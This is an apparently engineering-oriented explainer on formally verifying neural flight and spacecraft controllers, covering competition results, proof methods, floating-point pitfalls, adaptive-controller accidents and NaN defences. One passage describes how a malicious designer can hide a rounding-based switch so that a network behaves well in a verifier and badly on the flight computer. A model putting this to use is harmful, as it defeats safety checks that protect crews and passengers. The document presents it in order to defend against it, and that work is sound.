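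The ESA project on spacecraft controllers approximates the spacecraft's motion with Taylor polynomials. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error below 0.0003 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. One such polynomial can describe all the trajectories that start in a small patch of states, and the method divides the patch if the approximation becomes too inaccurate. The team can then derive a polynomial for an event, such as the closest approach to another spacecraft, and bound it with interval arithmetic. Adding an upper bound on the remaining error guarantees the result for every starting point in the patch.

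A controller that runs at a higher frequency usually flies better but is harder to verify. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that the same flight time then takes more steps, and each step adds some error. The researchers approximated the network with local linear models with a bounded error, which allowed them to analyse a controller that acts continuously.

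### The 2026 ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition that includes tools for proving properties of neural controllers in closed loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 problems. Three of the tools tried most of the aircraft and spacecraft problems:

| Problem | Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
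|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Position and attitude stay in bounds for 2 s | disproved, 7 s | disproved, 6 s | disproved, 2 s |
| Attitude control | Rotating body avoids a set of states for 3 s | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | Altitude settles near 1 within 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | Speed stays below a limit for 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

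The last three columns show computing times. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour on the quadrotor because it divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes.

The proved cases are narrow. In the attitude problem, each of the six state variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide, and the proof covers three seconds. The airplane problem is artificial, with a mass of 1 and a gravity of 1, and its starting attitudes extend to the permitted limit. JuliaReach found a starting state from which the aircraft leaves its permitted sideways range within 0.7 seconds.

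Nobody has yet solved the docking problem, although JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The margin is also small. At the closest starting distance, the fastest starting state moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit is 0.403.

The tools checked VerticalCAS at four starting rates of climb. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved two cases safe and found collisions in the other two. When the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach could prove only one case safe. Each case took less than half a second to check.

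The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which changes some results. The other three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a target range in time, while immrax disproved it. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues call immrax's result a proof in their text but a disproof in their table, so it is unclear which they meant.

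*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems a year earlier. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds doesn't show that the vehicle is safe after that. An engineer can remove the time limit by finding a function of the state that can only change in a safe direction. Mandal, Amir and colleagues describe two kinds in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. A barrier function is above some threshold in every unsafe state, and the controller never lets it rise past that threshold. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it keeps decreasing, so the vehicle eventually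 approaches the target.

For the toy aircraft, V = (pitch − 5)² does both jobs. The controller reduces the distance from 5 degrees by a fifth per cycle, which multiplies V by 0.64. If the pitch starts between 0 and 1 degree, V starts at no more than 25 and then only shrinks. A pitch above 10 degrees would require V to be greater than 25, so the pitch never exceeds 10 degrees. This two-line argument holds for every cycle, whereas the interval analysis failed in cycle 13.

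Finding such a function for a real vehicle is much harder. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V, and a verifier then has to check that the conditions hold at every state in a region. Mandal and colleagues did this for a version of the docking problem and proved that the controller behaves safely.

They also used k-induction to prove that a controller eventually reaches the docking region. This method starts from an arbitrary state and shows that a quantity such as the distance to the target always falls over a fixed number of steps. For the proof to work, the team had to simplify the problem considerably by reducing the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, replacing the hyperbolic tangent with ReLU, and cutting the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. Their reachability methods failed even on this simplified problem.

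Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical motion, offers another way to remove the time limit. Its central formula here has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

The goal is to prove that, from any permitted starting state, the vehicle is safe after any number of control steps, each followed by a period of motion. An engineer first proves this for an envelope, a rule that permits many commands. For a car following another, the envelope might always permit full braking but permit acceleration only when the gap is large enough. The engineer then only has to prove that the network always chooses a command the envelope permits. A network verifier can check this because it concerns the network alone. Together, the two proofs show that the closed loop is safe.

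Teuber and colleagues applied this method to eight VerticalCAS networks, using an envelope that an earlier study had proved safe. They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds away, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. The two networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. Mapping all their dangerous regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, and the worst network had 49,428 of them. When the team allowed intruders to climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two networks they had proved safe in level flight.

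These networks have 270 ReLUs each, so such proofs are feasible for small controllers over a wide input domain. Most of the networks failed, which is also a good reason to attempt the proof.

### From real numbers to flight code

Almost all these proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such a proof can be false for the program that actually runs. They applied a verifier called MIPVerify to networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. For a given image, the verifier would prove that no small change to the pixels could alter the classification.

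Jia and Rinard darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its classification. They then used MIPVerify to find the most dangerous permitted change and added random disturbances of up to 0.0000002 per pixel. They tested 64 images with each of five ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a permitted image that the program classified differently. A fast algorithm for graphics processors failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other four ways each failed in 8 to 18. Jia and Rinard also cite a report that MIPVerify returned NaN on some networks from which engineers had removed connections.

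Those were ordinary networks with carefully chosen inputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* goes further, with networks that contain a hidden switch. One switch computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 in binary32, because 16,777,217 does not fit the format and rounds down. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. A malicious designer can use this difference to make a network behave well in the verifier and badly on the flight computer. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. One study tested eight verifiers, and each missed this change in behavior in at least one setting.

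Another switch depends on the order of addition. Adding 512 ones, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216 gives 512 in binary32. Adding 16,777,216 first gives 0, because rounding removes each 1 added after it. Processors that add in parallel may use either order. With a related switch, the same network on the same graphics processor failed when it received one image at a time and worked when it received ten at a time.

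An honestly trained controller is very unlikely to contain such a switch. Rounding usually changes its output by a tiny amount, and whether that matters depends on the kind of command. If rounding changes the toy aircraft's command by up to d degrees, the distance from the target after one cycle is at most 0.8 times the old distance plus 0.1d. An aircraft that starts within 5 degrees of the target therefore stays within 5 degrees as long as d is no more than 10, and rounding errors are millions of times smaller than that. ACAS Xu is more sensitive because it picks the lowest of five scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change a hard left turn to a hard right one.

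NaN has a larger effect than rounding. The code that picks the advisory might look like this:

```c
int best = 0;                          /* 0 = clear of conflict */
for (int i = 1; i < 5; i++)
    if (score[i] < score[best]) best = i;
```

If all five scores are NaN, every comparison is false and the program advises "clear of conflict", wherever the intruder is. A proof of Property 3 over the real numbers is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this case. The proof that the output is finite therefore has to come first.

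### Closing the gap

Many verifiers already round their bounds outward, which protects against errors in their own arithmetic. Outward rounding also covers the flight code if the verifier follows the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations, but it may not if the order differs. For the sum that starts with 512 ones, interval analysis in the written order gives exactly 512 and misses 0, which a different order can produce.

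Engineers can instead leave an error margin. They first prove a bound on the difference between the real-number network and the flight code, and then prove safety with a margin at least that large. For ACAS Xu, the reachability analysis would follow every advisory whose score could be the lowest after an error of that size. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a margin without proof, such as verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming safety up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the gap covers the error. Murray's 2026 method, which supplied the rounding allowance for the finiteness proof, calculates such a margin.

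Changing the arithmetic can remove the problem. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the program can round away any numerical error. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, has bounded rounding errors and no NaN. It can still overflow, so the engineer has to prove that every sum stays in range. Researchers also know less about training such networks than about training ordinary ones.

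A code-level proof analyses the C program down to the individual bit, so it needs no separate margin for rounding. However, software verifiers solved few complete networks on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, and adding the vehicle's motion would make the task harder. For now, engineers can verify the small pieces around the network at code level, prove the closed loop safe in real-number arithmetic, and leave a margin for rounding between the two proofs.

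A bug in the verifier can invalidate all of these results. Jia and Rinard note that both Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally given incorrect results. A proof-producing verifier reduces this risk by writing out evidence that a much simpler program can check. In the case-splitting example, the evidence for the first case would be three statements: y = x, x ≤ 5 and y > 6. The first two give y ≤ 5, which contradicts the third. A checker can repeat this for every case in exact fractions and confirm that no case is missing. A small checker is also easier to qualify under DO-330 than a large solver. But the checked proof applies only to the model the verifier used, so evidence based on real numbers still needs a margin.

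### What every proof assumes

The vehicle model has to include everything that matters to the motion. Clavière and colleagues assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, so their 90.3% does not cover an intruder that turns. A proof based on the InnoCube team's simulator would have left out the delays in the reaction wheels. To account for wind or a delayed actuator, engineers can add a bounded disturbance to the equations, but a larger disturbance enlarges the reachable set and makes the proof more likely to fail.

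Most of these proofs also assume perfect sensors. This assumption is especially hard to justify for a camera, because nobody has a formula for every image it might record. In the aircraft-taxiing system that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied, a second network generates the images. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings, and produces a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The proof covers every image this network can generate, but it doesn't apply if rain on the lens produces a different one.

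The proof applies only if the weights stay unchanged, which excludes adaptive controllers. The state also has to remain inside the input domain. Clavière and colleagues suggest consulting their map of proved starting states during flight, and switching to a more robust controller when an encounter begins outside it. This check has to treat a NaN as outside the map.

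## Controllers that keep adapting in flight

Engineers usually make a controller adaptive to compensate for damage or for aircraft behavior that the designers did not predict. Because the controller's weights change in flight, they are part of the closed loop's state, along with pitch and speed, and a safety proof has to cover every set of weights the controller could reach. If a reachability analysis split the range of each of eight weights into ten intervals, it would need 100 million times as many boxes as for a fixed network. Adaptation also makes testing harder because the same sensor readings can produce different commands depending on what the aircraft did earlier.

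### One NaN in the weight update

Suppose that damage pushes the nose of the toy aircraft down at 4 degrees per second. A controller that computes u = 2e, where e is the pitch error, settles 2 degrees below its target, because it takes an error of 2 degrees to produce the 4 degrees of elevator that cancel the damage. An adaptive controller adds a correction w·x, where x is an input and w its weight, and updates the weight in every cycle:

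w ← w + γ·e·x·Δt.

Here γ is the learning rate and Δt is the length of a cycle. With x = 1 and γ = 1, w settles at 4 and the error disappears. Usually x is a measurement such as the pitch rate, so the correction varies with the aircraft's motion.

With x = 1, the update is an ordinary integrator, so a single NaN in the error e makes the weight w NaN permanently. Setting the learning rate γ to zero, a natural way to switch learning off, does not protect the weight, because 0 times NaN is NaN. All the weights that learn from the same error become NaN in the same cycle, even those whose inputs are zero. If the program saves its weights at shutdown and loads them before the next flight, restarting it doesn't remove the NaN.

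Unlike a fixed network, which keeps its weights, an adaptive network loses what it has learned after a bad reading. Resetting w to zero gives the toy aircraft a finite command again, but its pitch sinks back towards 3 degrees until the controller relearns the correction. A badly damaged aircraft might go out of control before then.

### Recursive least squares

Some adaptive controllers learn a model of the damaged aircraft and compute their commands from it. They often use recursive least squares, a method for estimating a list of coefficients φ from inputs θ and a measured output ε. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, a study from the research institute SRI International, gives the steps for each new measurement:

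d = 1 + θᵀRθ
φ ← φ + Rθ(ε − φᵀθ)/d
R ← (I − Rθθᵀ/d)R

The matrix R describes how uncertain the coefficients still are. It starts with large numbers, such as 10,000, on its diagonal and shrinks as data arrive. In exact arithmetic θᵀRθ is never negative, so d is at least 1 and the divisions are safe.

Rounding can break this guarantee. Suppose that errors from earlier updates have left R, in binary32, as

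| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000001 |
| 1.0000001 | 1 |

where 1.0000001 stands for the next binary32 number above 1. In exact arithmetic, R could never have off-diagonal entries larger than both diagonal ones. If the two inputs are now 2,048 and −2,048, θᵀRθ is exactly −1 and d is 0. The coefficients become infinite, or NaN if the prediction error was zero. Every entry of R becomes infinity minus infinity, which is NaN, and so do all later estimates. Engineers can avoid a negative θᵀRθ by storing a square root of R instead of R itself.

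Rounding can also stop the learning without producing a NaN. If there is a single coefficient, R is 10,000 and the input is 100, then θᵀRθ is 100 million, and adding 1 to it in binary32 changes nothing. The update then sets R to exactly 0 instead of about 0.0001, so the estimate never changes again. In exact arithmetic, the next measurement with the same input would correct half of the prediction error.

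Tiwari found a different weakness in a model of an adaptive flight controller. The inputs kept the outputs close to zero, which the all-zero starting estimate already predicted, so the procedure learned very slowly. In a separate test with 0.1% random variation in the inputs, the estimate was still 10% wrong after 10,000 steps. Multiplying the flight data by 100,000 or more sped up the learning. But this also multiplies θᵀRθ by at least 10 billion, which makes rounding more likely to remove the 1 from d.

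### Protecting the weights

Designers have several ways to keep weights under control. The bounds in this table assume exact arithmetic:

| Protection | What an engineer can prove with it | Effect on a NaN in e |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each weight to between −W and W | Every weight stays in a known range | Depends on how the programmer wrote the limiter |
| Dead zone: learn only if the error exceeds a threshold | Small errors do not change the weights | Depends on how the programmer wrote the test |
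| Normalised update: divide γ by 1 + x² | One update changes w by at most γ·\|e\|·Δt/2 | None |
| Decay: multiply w by k, slightly below 1, in each cycle | If \|e·x\| is at most M, \|w\| never exceeds γMΔt/(1 − k), provided it starts below that | None |
| Restore saved weights after a fault | Learning resumes from weights that the proof covers | Removes it, if a check detects it and the saved copy is valid |

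The limit is the most useful of these for a safety proof, because it lets the engineer ignore how the controller learns. For example, the undamaged toy aircraft's 10-degree margin for rounding errors applies equally to a learned correction, even if the learning rule is bad. A proof for the damaged aircraft would also need a bound on the damage.

A dead zone can block a NaN by accident:

```c
if (fabsf(e) < dead) e = 0.0f;
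w = w + gamma * e * x * dt;                            /* NaN reaches w */

if (fabsf(e) >= dead) w = w + gamma * e * x * dt;      /* NaN does not  */
```

The second version still fails if x is NaN. It is safer to check the new weight before storing it:

```c
float w_new = w + gamma * e * x * dt;
if (w_new >= -W && w_new <= W) w = w_new;              /* else keep w   */
```

If options such as -ffast-math are off and w starts within its limits, it stays within them whatever e and x contain. The command in the current cycle still needs its own check, because the conventional part of the controller also uses e.

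### The X-15 accident

The earliest adaptive flight controllers had no neural networks. One of the three X-15 rocket planes had a control system that adjusted its own gains, the factors by which it multiplied errors in the aircraft's rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and was then meant to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The aircraft therefore responded much the same way in thin and dense air, without the system having to measure the air. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA considered this X-15 superior to the two with conventional controls.

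But the system set its gain based on small oscillations, so anything that imitated or hid them could make the gain wrong. Electrical noise drove the gains too low. Large pilot commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillations, and the gain then rose past the stable value. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

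On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the accident to arcing in the motor of an experiment, which began a minute after release and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft yawed off course and entered a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

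The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system started driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system when he switched to manual control. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble.

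The adaptive system therefore did not start the accident, but it contributed heavily to the outcome. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the accident as the only one in aerospace in which a crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so the lack of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that adaptive systems are safe.

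### The F-15 flights

NASA began flying an adaptive neural controller on a modified F-15 fighter in early 2006. The aim was to help a pilot control an aircraft with a jammed control surface or damaged aerodynamics. A conventional controller computed the basic command, and for each axis a small network added a correction. The correction was a weighted sum of inputs such as roll rate and pitch command, so each network had only one layer of weights. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give an update law that amounts to

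w ← w + γ(e·x − L·|e|·w)Δt,

where e is a learning signal computed from the tracking error and L is a small constant. The last term pulls large weights back towards zero. If |x| is at most X, it outweighs the learning term as soon as |w| exceeds X/L, so the weights cannot grow beyond that.

Burken and colleagues report a proof that the weights and tracking errors stay bounded. The proof treats the learning law as a differential equation, but the computer updates the weights in steps. Each step multiplies the old weight by 1 − γL|e|Δt and then adds the new learning. If a large error makes γL|e|Δt greater than 2, this factor is below −1, and the weight can change sign and grow in every cycle until it overflows. The proof applies to the program only if the errors are small enough or the steps short enough.

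The first version, Gen2, helped when NASA simulated damaged aerodynamics by changing how the canards, the small surfaces near the nose, responded to the angle of attack. It did worse when NASA locked one of the stabilators, the tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pilots rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In precise formation flying with a stabilator locked, the average rating was 4 without the networks and 5 with them.

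The networks had made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and enlarge its swings. One of their inputs was the conventional controller's output, which depended on the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the networks and the flight computer created errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing. As it grew, the controller reacted more strongly, which caused oscillation and larger errors, and these made the weight grow even faster.

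The designers had given each input its own dead zone to stop the networks from adapting to a healthy aircraft. After a failure, some dead zones blocked almost all the information while others passed nearly everything. The revised version, Gen2a, removed the problematic input and used a single dead zone per axis, normalised updates and weight decay. In banking manoeuvres with a locked stabilator, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with Gen2a, and the average rating for formation flying improved to 3. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

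### How NASA cleared the F-15 for flight

NASA did not rely on the stability proof to keep the pilot safe. The networks ran on a single processor, and *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, treats a hard-over command from that processor as the worst case. The first monitor switched to the conventional controller if the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as an acceleration limit. In simulation, a hard-over in pitch triggered the monitor at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a roll test, the monitor never triggered.

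They added a "floating limiter", a window that slowly follows the network's command. The command can change at full speed within the window, but if it reaches the edge, the limiter slows it down and stops the network's learning. If this lasts longer than a set time, between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds, the conventional controller takes over. In the simulated pitch hard-over, this kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

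A NaN from the network would probably not have reached the limiter as a NaN, because the software scaled its 64-bit numbers to 16 bits before sending them to the flight computers. The limiter would have treated an extreme value from this conversion as a hard-over, but it might not have reacted to a zero, which would have removed the correction.

NASA also restricted the tests to altitudes between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, which left time to recover. In one simulator test without any failure, four weights in the yaw network kept growing throughout. They stayed well below 1, but a short test can't show where such growth would end.

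### A NaN in the F-15 model

In 2001, engineers used an early model of this controller to study neural networks, and a NASA team later found a NaN fault in that model (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010, *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*). The team ran 487 ten-second simulations with different settings for eight conventional gains and three learning gains. Slightly over half produced a NaN. When the team removed the networks and repeated the runs, none did.

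A statistical search linked the NaNs to one roll gain. More than 90% of runs with that gain between 0.54 and 0.60 failed, but failures were also common at other values, so the search found no safe range and no cause. The team then tried running the whole simulation in MCP, a model checker that runs C++ code through its possible states, but MCP ran out of memory during the first cycle.

Thompson and colleagues solved this by combining the methods. They recorded the roll network's inputs and outputs and found a time step at which every input was finite but an output was NaN. They gave MCP those inputs and the code for the roll network alone, and it traced the NaN to an exponential function whose input the program had never checked for size. Limiting that input eliminated the NaNs. The researchers note that the fault could have been fatal on a real aircraft.

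This is the clearest published evidence that a neural flight controller can generate a NaN from ordinary inputs. The controller was research code and the team did not have its original requirements, so we can infer little about flight software from the failure rate. The repair passed the team's simulations, but to prove that the NaN could not return, they would have had to show that no reachable weights could cause another overflow.

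### What SRI proved

Tiwari verified a closely related controller using bounded verification, which fixes the general form of a proof in advance and uses a solver to find the missing numbers. In this case, the form was a Lyapunov function.

Let e be the error in one rotation rate, I its integral over time, and δ the difference between the network's correction and the true effect of the damage. The model is

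e' = −K_p·e − K_i·I + δ and I' = e,

where a prime means rate of change and K_p and K_i are the fixed gains of the conventional controller. Take V = e² + K_i·I². Its rate of change is

V' = 2e(−K_p·e − K_i·I + δ) + 2K_i·I·e = 2e(δ − K_p·e),

which is negative whenever |e| exceeds |δ|/K_p. A large error therefore cannot last. In roll, K_p is about 5, so the error keeps returning to about a fifth of the network's mistake. Tiwari had the solver search for the factor in front of I², and obtained three results:

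| Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|
| The error always comes back to 1 or less | δ never exceeds 1 |
| The squared error always comes back, at least in the limit, to 0.05·δ² or less | No bound on δ |
| The closed loop is stable and the weights stay bounded | The damage and the network's basis functions never change |

The first two results hold for any weights and any kind of damage, but they don't establish how large δ can become, which the learning has to control. They also don't limit the error between one return and the next, when it could overload the aircraft. The third result includes the learning law but assumes that the basis functions stay constant. The network computes these functions from inputs such as the roll rate, so they normally change whenever the aircraft moves. Tiwari calls the assumption strong and reports that weakening it remains a challenge.

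All three proofs use real numbers and continuous time, so they cannot rule out an overflow in a basis function such as the exponential in the F-15 model. An engineer would have to prove separately that the weights and every intermediate result stay finite.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA plans to approve "learned" systems before "learning" ones, so adaptive controllers will have to wait. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA at first accepts only offline supervised learning and separates training from use in flight. EASA's process verifies a static model under configuration control, but a network that changes its own weights has no single version to verify.

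No public record shows that either agency has approved a neural flight controller that learns in flight. The network approved for Collins Aerospace is frozen, as were those on InnoCube and Astrobee in 2025. NASA has been more open to adaptive control without neural networks. VanZwieten (2017) reports that NASA added an adaptive element to the baseline design of its Space Launch System rocket in November 2012. NASA tested a prototype on a piloted F/A-18 fighter, which imitated the rocket's slower response on more than 100 simulated trajectories.

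### Whether adaptation is worth the risk

Nobody can predict every kind of damage, and a controller designed for an intact aircraft may be unable to fly a damaged one. In that situation, even an imperfect adaptive controller could save lives. In its tests, Gen2a halved the largest roll-rate error without any information about which surface had failed.

The case against certifying an adaptive controller is that the damage it is meant for is rare. Suppose that damage only an adaptive controller could survive happens once in 100 million flight hours, and that adaptation saves the aircraft half the time. It then saves one aircraft per 200 million hours. A controller that learns on every flight is worthwhile only if faults in its learning destroy healthy aircraft less often than that, and no practical test programme could show this. Adaptation can also make a damaged aircraft harder to fly than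 it would be with the conventional controller alone, as it did in the Gen2 flights.

Switching learning on only after a failure would reduce the risk to healthy aircraft. But the aircraft then depends on detecting the failure correctly, and the controller has to learn while the aircraft is already impaired. Assuming tight limits on the weights makes a proof easier, but Thompson and colleagues point out that such assumptions usually restrict the controller's ability to adapt.

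Engineers can handle slow changes, such as wear in a satellite's reaction wheels, by retraining the network on the ground, verifying the new weights and uploading them. The controller is then a fixed network between uploads. Sudden damage is the strongest reason to let a controller learn in flight, but it is also the hardest case to certify because it leaves no time to verify new weights on the ground.

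## Catching a NaN in flight

A proof that a controller's output is always finite assumes that the weights in memory are the ones the engineers verified and that every input lies in the input domain. In flight, radiation can change a weight, and a faulty sensor driver can deliver any bit pattern. The flight program therefore needs its own checks and a safe response if one fails.

### Bit flips

EASA's *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) lists fly-by-wire controls, autopilots and engine controllers among the systems that cosmic rays can disturb. These upsets are more likely at high altitude and near the poles. They may go unnoticed, and a later ground test may not reproduce them. ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, which followed the Qantas 72 investigation, reports that EASA had asked about such upsets when certifying the A380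 and A350, but that no formal rule required manufacturers to consider them.

A flipped bit is a convenient explanation for a fault because it leaves no trace. An engine maker said one caused a fault in an engine controller, but James Albright, a Gulfstream pilot, suspects a software error instead. Checking the number itself works whether the cause is a flipped bit or a software error.

The binary32 number 1.5 is 0x3FC00000 in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit, which is bit 30 counting from 0 on the right, changes the leading 3 (0011) to 7 (0111). The result, 0x7FC00000, is a NaN.

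| Value | Bits before | Bits after flipping bit 30 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0x3F000000 | 0x7F000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 1.0 | 0x3F800000 | 0x7F800000 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 0x3FC00000 | 0x7FC00000 | NaN |
| 3.0 | 0x40400000 | 0x00400000 | about 5.9 × 10^-39 |

A single bit flip can turn a number of ordinary size into a NaN only if its absolute value is between 1 and 2. In smaller numbers, flipping bit 30 multiplies the value by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Most weights are small, so the flip is more likely to produce a huge finite weight. That weight can cause an overflow to infinity in a later layer, and subtracting infinity from infinity then gives a NaN.

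*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) flipped bits in a network for detecting anomalies in satellite data. Bit 30 was 0 in all its weights, and setting it to 1 could produce infinity or NaN. Flips in the fraction bits did little or no harm.

*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) uses a rate of about 10^-5 upsets per bit per day for one type of memory in a 550-kilometre orbit. A network the size of the one flown on InnoCube has 11,075 weights and biases, or 354,400 bits in binary32. At that rate it would have about 3.5 bit flips a day, including one in a top exponent bit every nine days. The true rate depends heavily on the chip, but a satellite that flies for years should expect some flips.

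Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit. According to *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), it typically cannot correct several flips at once, and some devices omit it to save chip area and computation. Many spacecraft also scrub their memory, periodically rereading it and repairing errors. Scrubbing leaves intervals between passes, according to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), and a controller that runs many times a second can use a corrupted weight during one of them.

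### Four places to check

A NaN-safe test states what it accepts, so that anything else fails:

```c
static int ok(float x, float lo, float hi)
{
    return x >= lo && x <= hi;    /* false for NaN */
}
```

This function rejects NaN, both infinities and finite numbers outside the range. If a flipped bit turns one of the limits into NaN, the function rejects every input, which is usually the safer way to fail.

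**Inputs.** The program should test every reading before it enters a filter or the network. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, gives a NaN check as one example of how to condition incoming data. It also requires consistency checks, which can catch a NaN that a driver has already turned into an ordinary number. For example, at 80 cycles per second, an aircraft pitching up at 2 degrees per second moves 0.025 degrees per cycle. If its pitch reading jumps by 3 degrees between cycles, the reading is wrong, even though 3 degrees is a valid pitch angle.

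Stored state, such as integrators, filter estimates and the previous command, needs the same test before the program saves it, because a saved NaN persists after its cause is gone. Fixed weights should not change, so the program can compare their checksum with the one computed before flight. A checksum catches any single bit flip, even one that leaves a weight with a plausible value. When the check fails, the program can reload the weights from a protected copy. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) avoids the copy by training a network so that its intact weights contain enough information to reconstruct damaged ones, although an approximate repair produces a network that nobody has verified. For the same 5% loss of accuracy, this method allowed about twice as long between memory scrubs as no protection, compared with 1.6 times as long for ordinary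 error correction.

The check on the network's output has to come before any limiter, because a limiter might replace a NaN with its minimum or maximum value. This check still misses a NaN that a ReLU layer has turned into zero, so the hidden layers need a check too. The finiteness proof supplies the limits for the hidden-layer check. In the worked example, no first-layer sum could exceed 11, apart from rounding, so a sum of 10^30 means something has corrupted the memory.

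The processor's exception flags are a second way to detect a NaN. CERT, SEI's security team, recommends clearing them before a calculation and reading them afterwards. If the network produces a NaN that does not appear in its output, the invalid-operation flag stays set. The flags do not reveal a quiet NaN that arrives from a sensor, and CERT warns that many systems fail to set them for some conversions to integers.

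The last NaN check belongs just before the final command is converted to an integer. A PX4 user found such a check in the autopilot's output code and described it in *NANs not passing to mixer on PX4IO on actuator_controls_0*. The check replaced NaN with 0, which became a 1,500-microsecond pulse on a scale from 1,000 to 2,000. That would be neutral for a control surface, but it is half throttle for a motor on the same scale, and the user had wanted NaN to switch the motor off.

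Detecting a NaN and choosing its replacement are thus separate decisions. The documentation of ROS, a widely used collection of robotics software, includes a limiter with the comment "Works w/ NAN". If x is not above the lower limit, the limiter sets x to the lower limit. A NaN fails that comparison, so the limiter catches it but outputs the lower limit, which is a hard-over command.

Developers who must follow MISRA Directive 4.15 can use a tool to look for missing checks for NaN and infinity. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.15* describes one that accepts the C function `isfinite` but flags a program that checks only for NaN or only for infinity. The tool does not flag a program that stores an unchecked result in a global variable, a common way to pass a command between tasks.

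### Compiler options that remove the checks

The C function isnan tests whether a number is NaN. With the option -ffinite-math-only, GCC replaces the call with "false", as *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?* explains. Both -ffast-math and -Ofast turn this option on. In *For -ffinite-math-only -OFast is not mentioned*, Krzikalla (2020) reported that the GCC manual had left out -Ofast.

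A range test is also at risk. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021) shows that the compiler may turn a comparison around and swap the two branches. For example, it may compile the first line below as if it were the second:

```c
if (x >= lo) accept(); else reject();     /* NaN is rejected */
if (x <  lo) reject(); else accept();     /* NaN is accepted */
```

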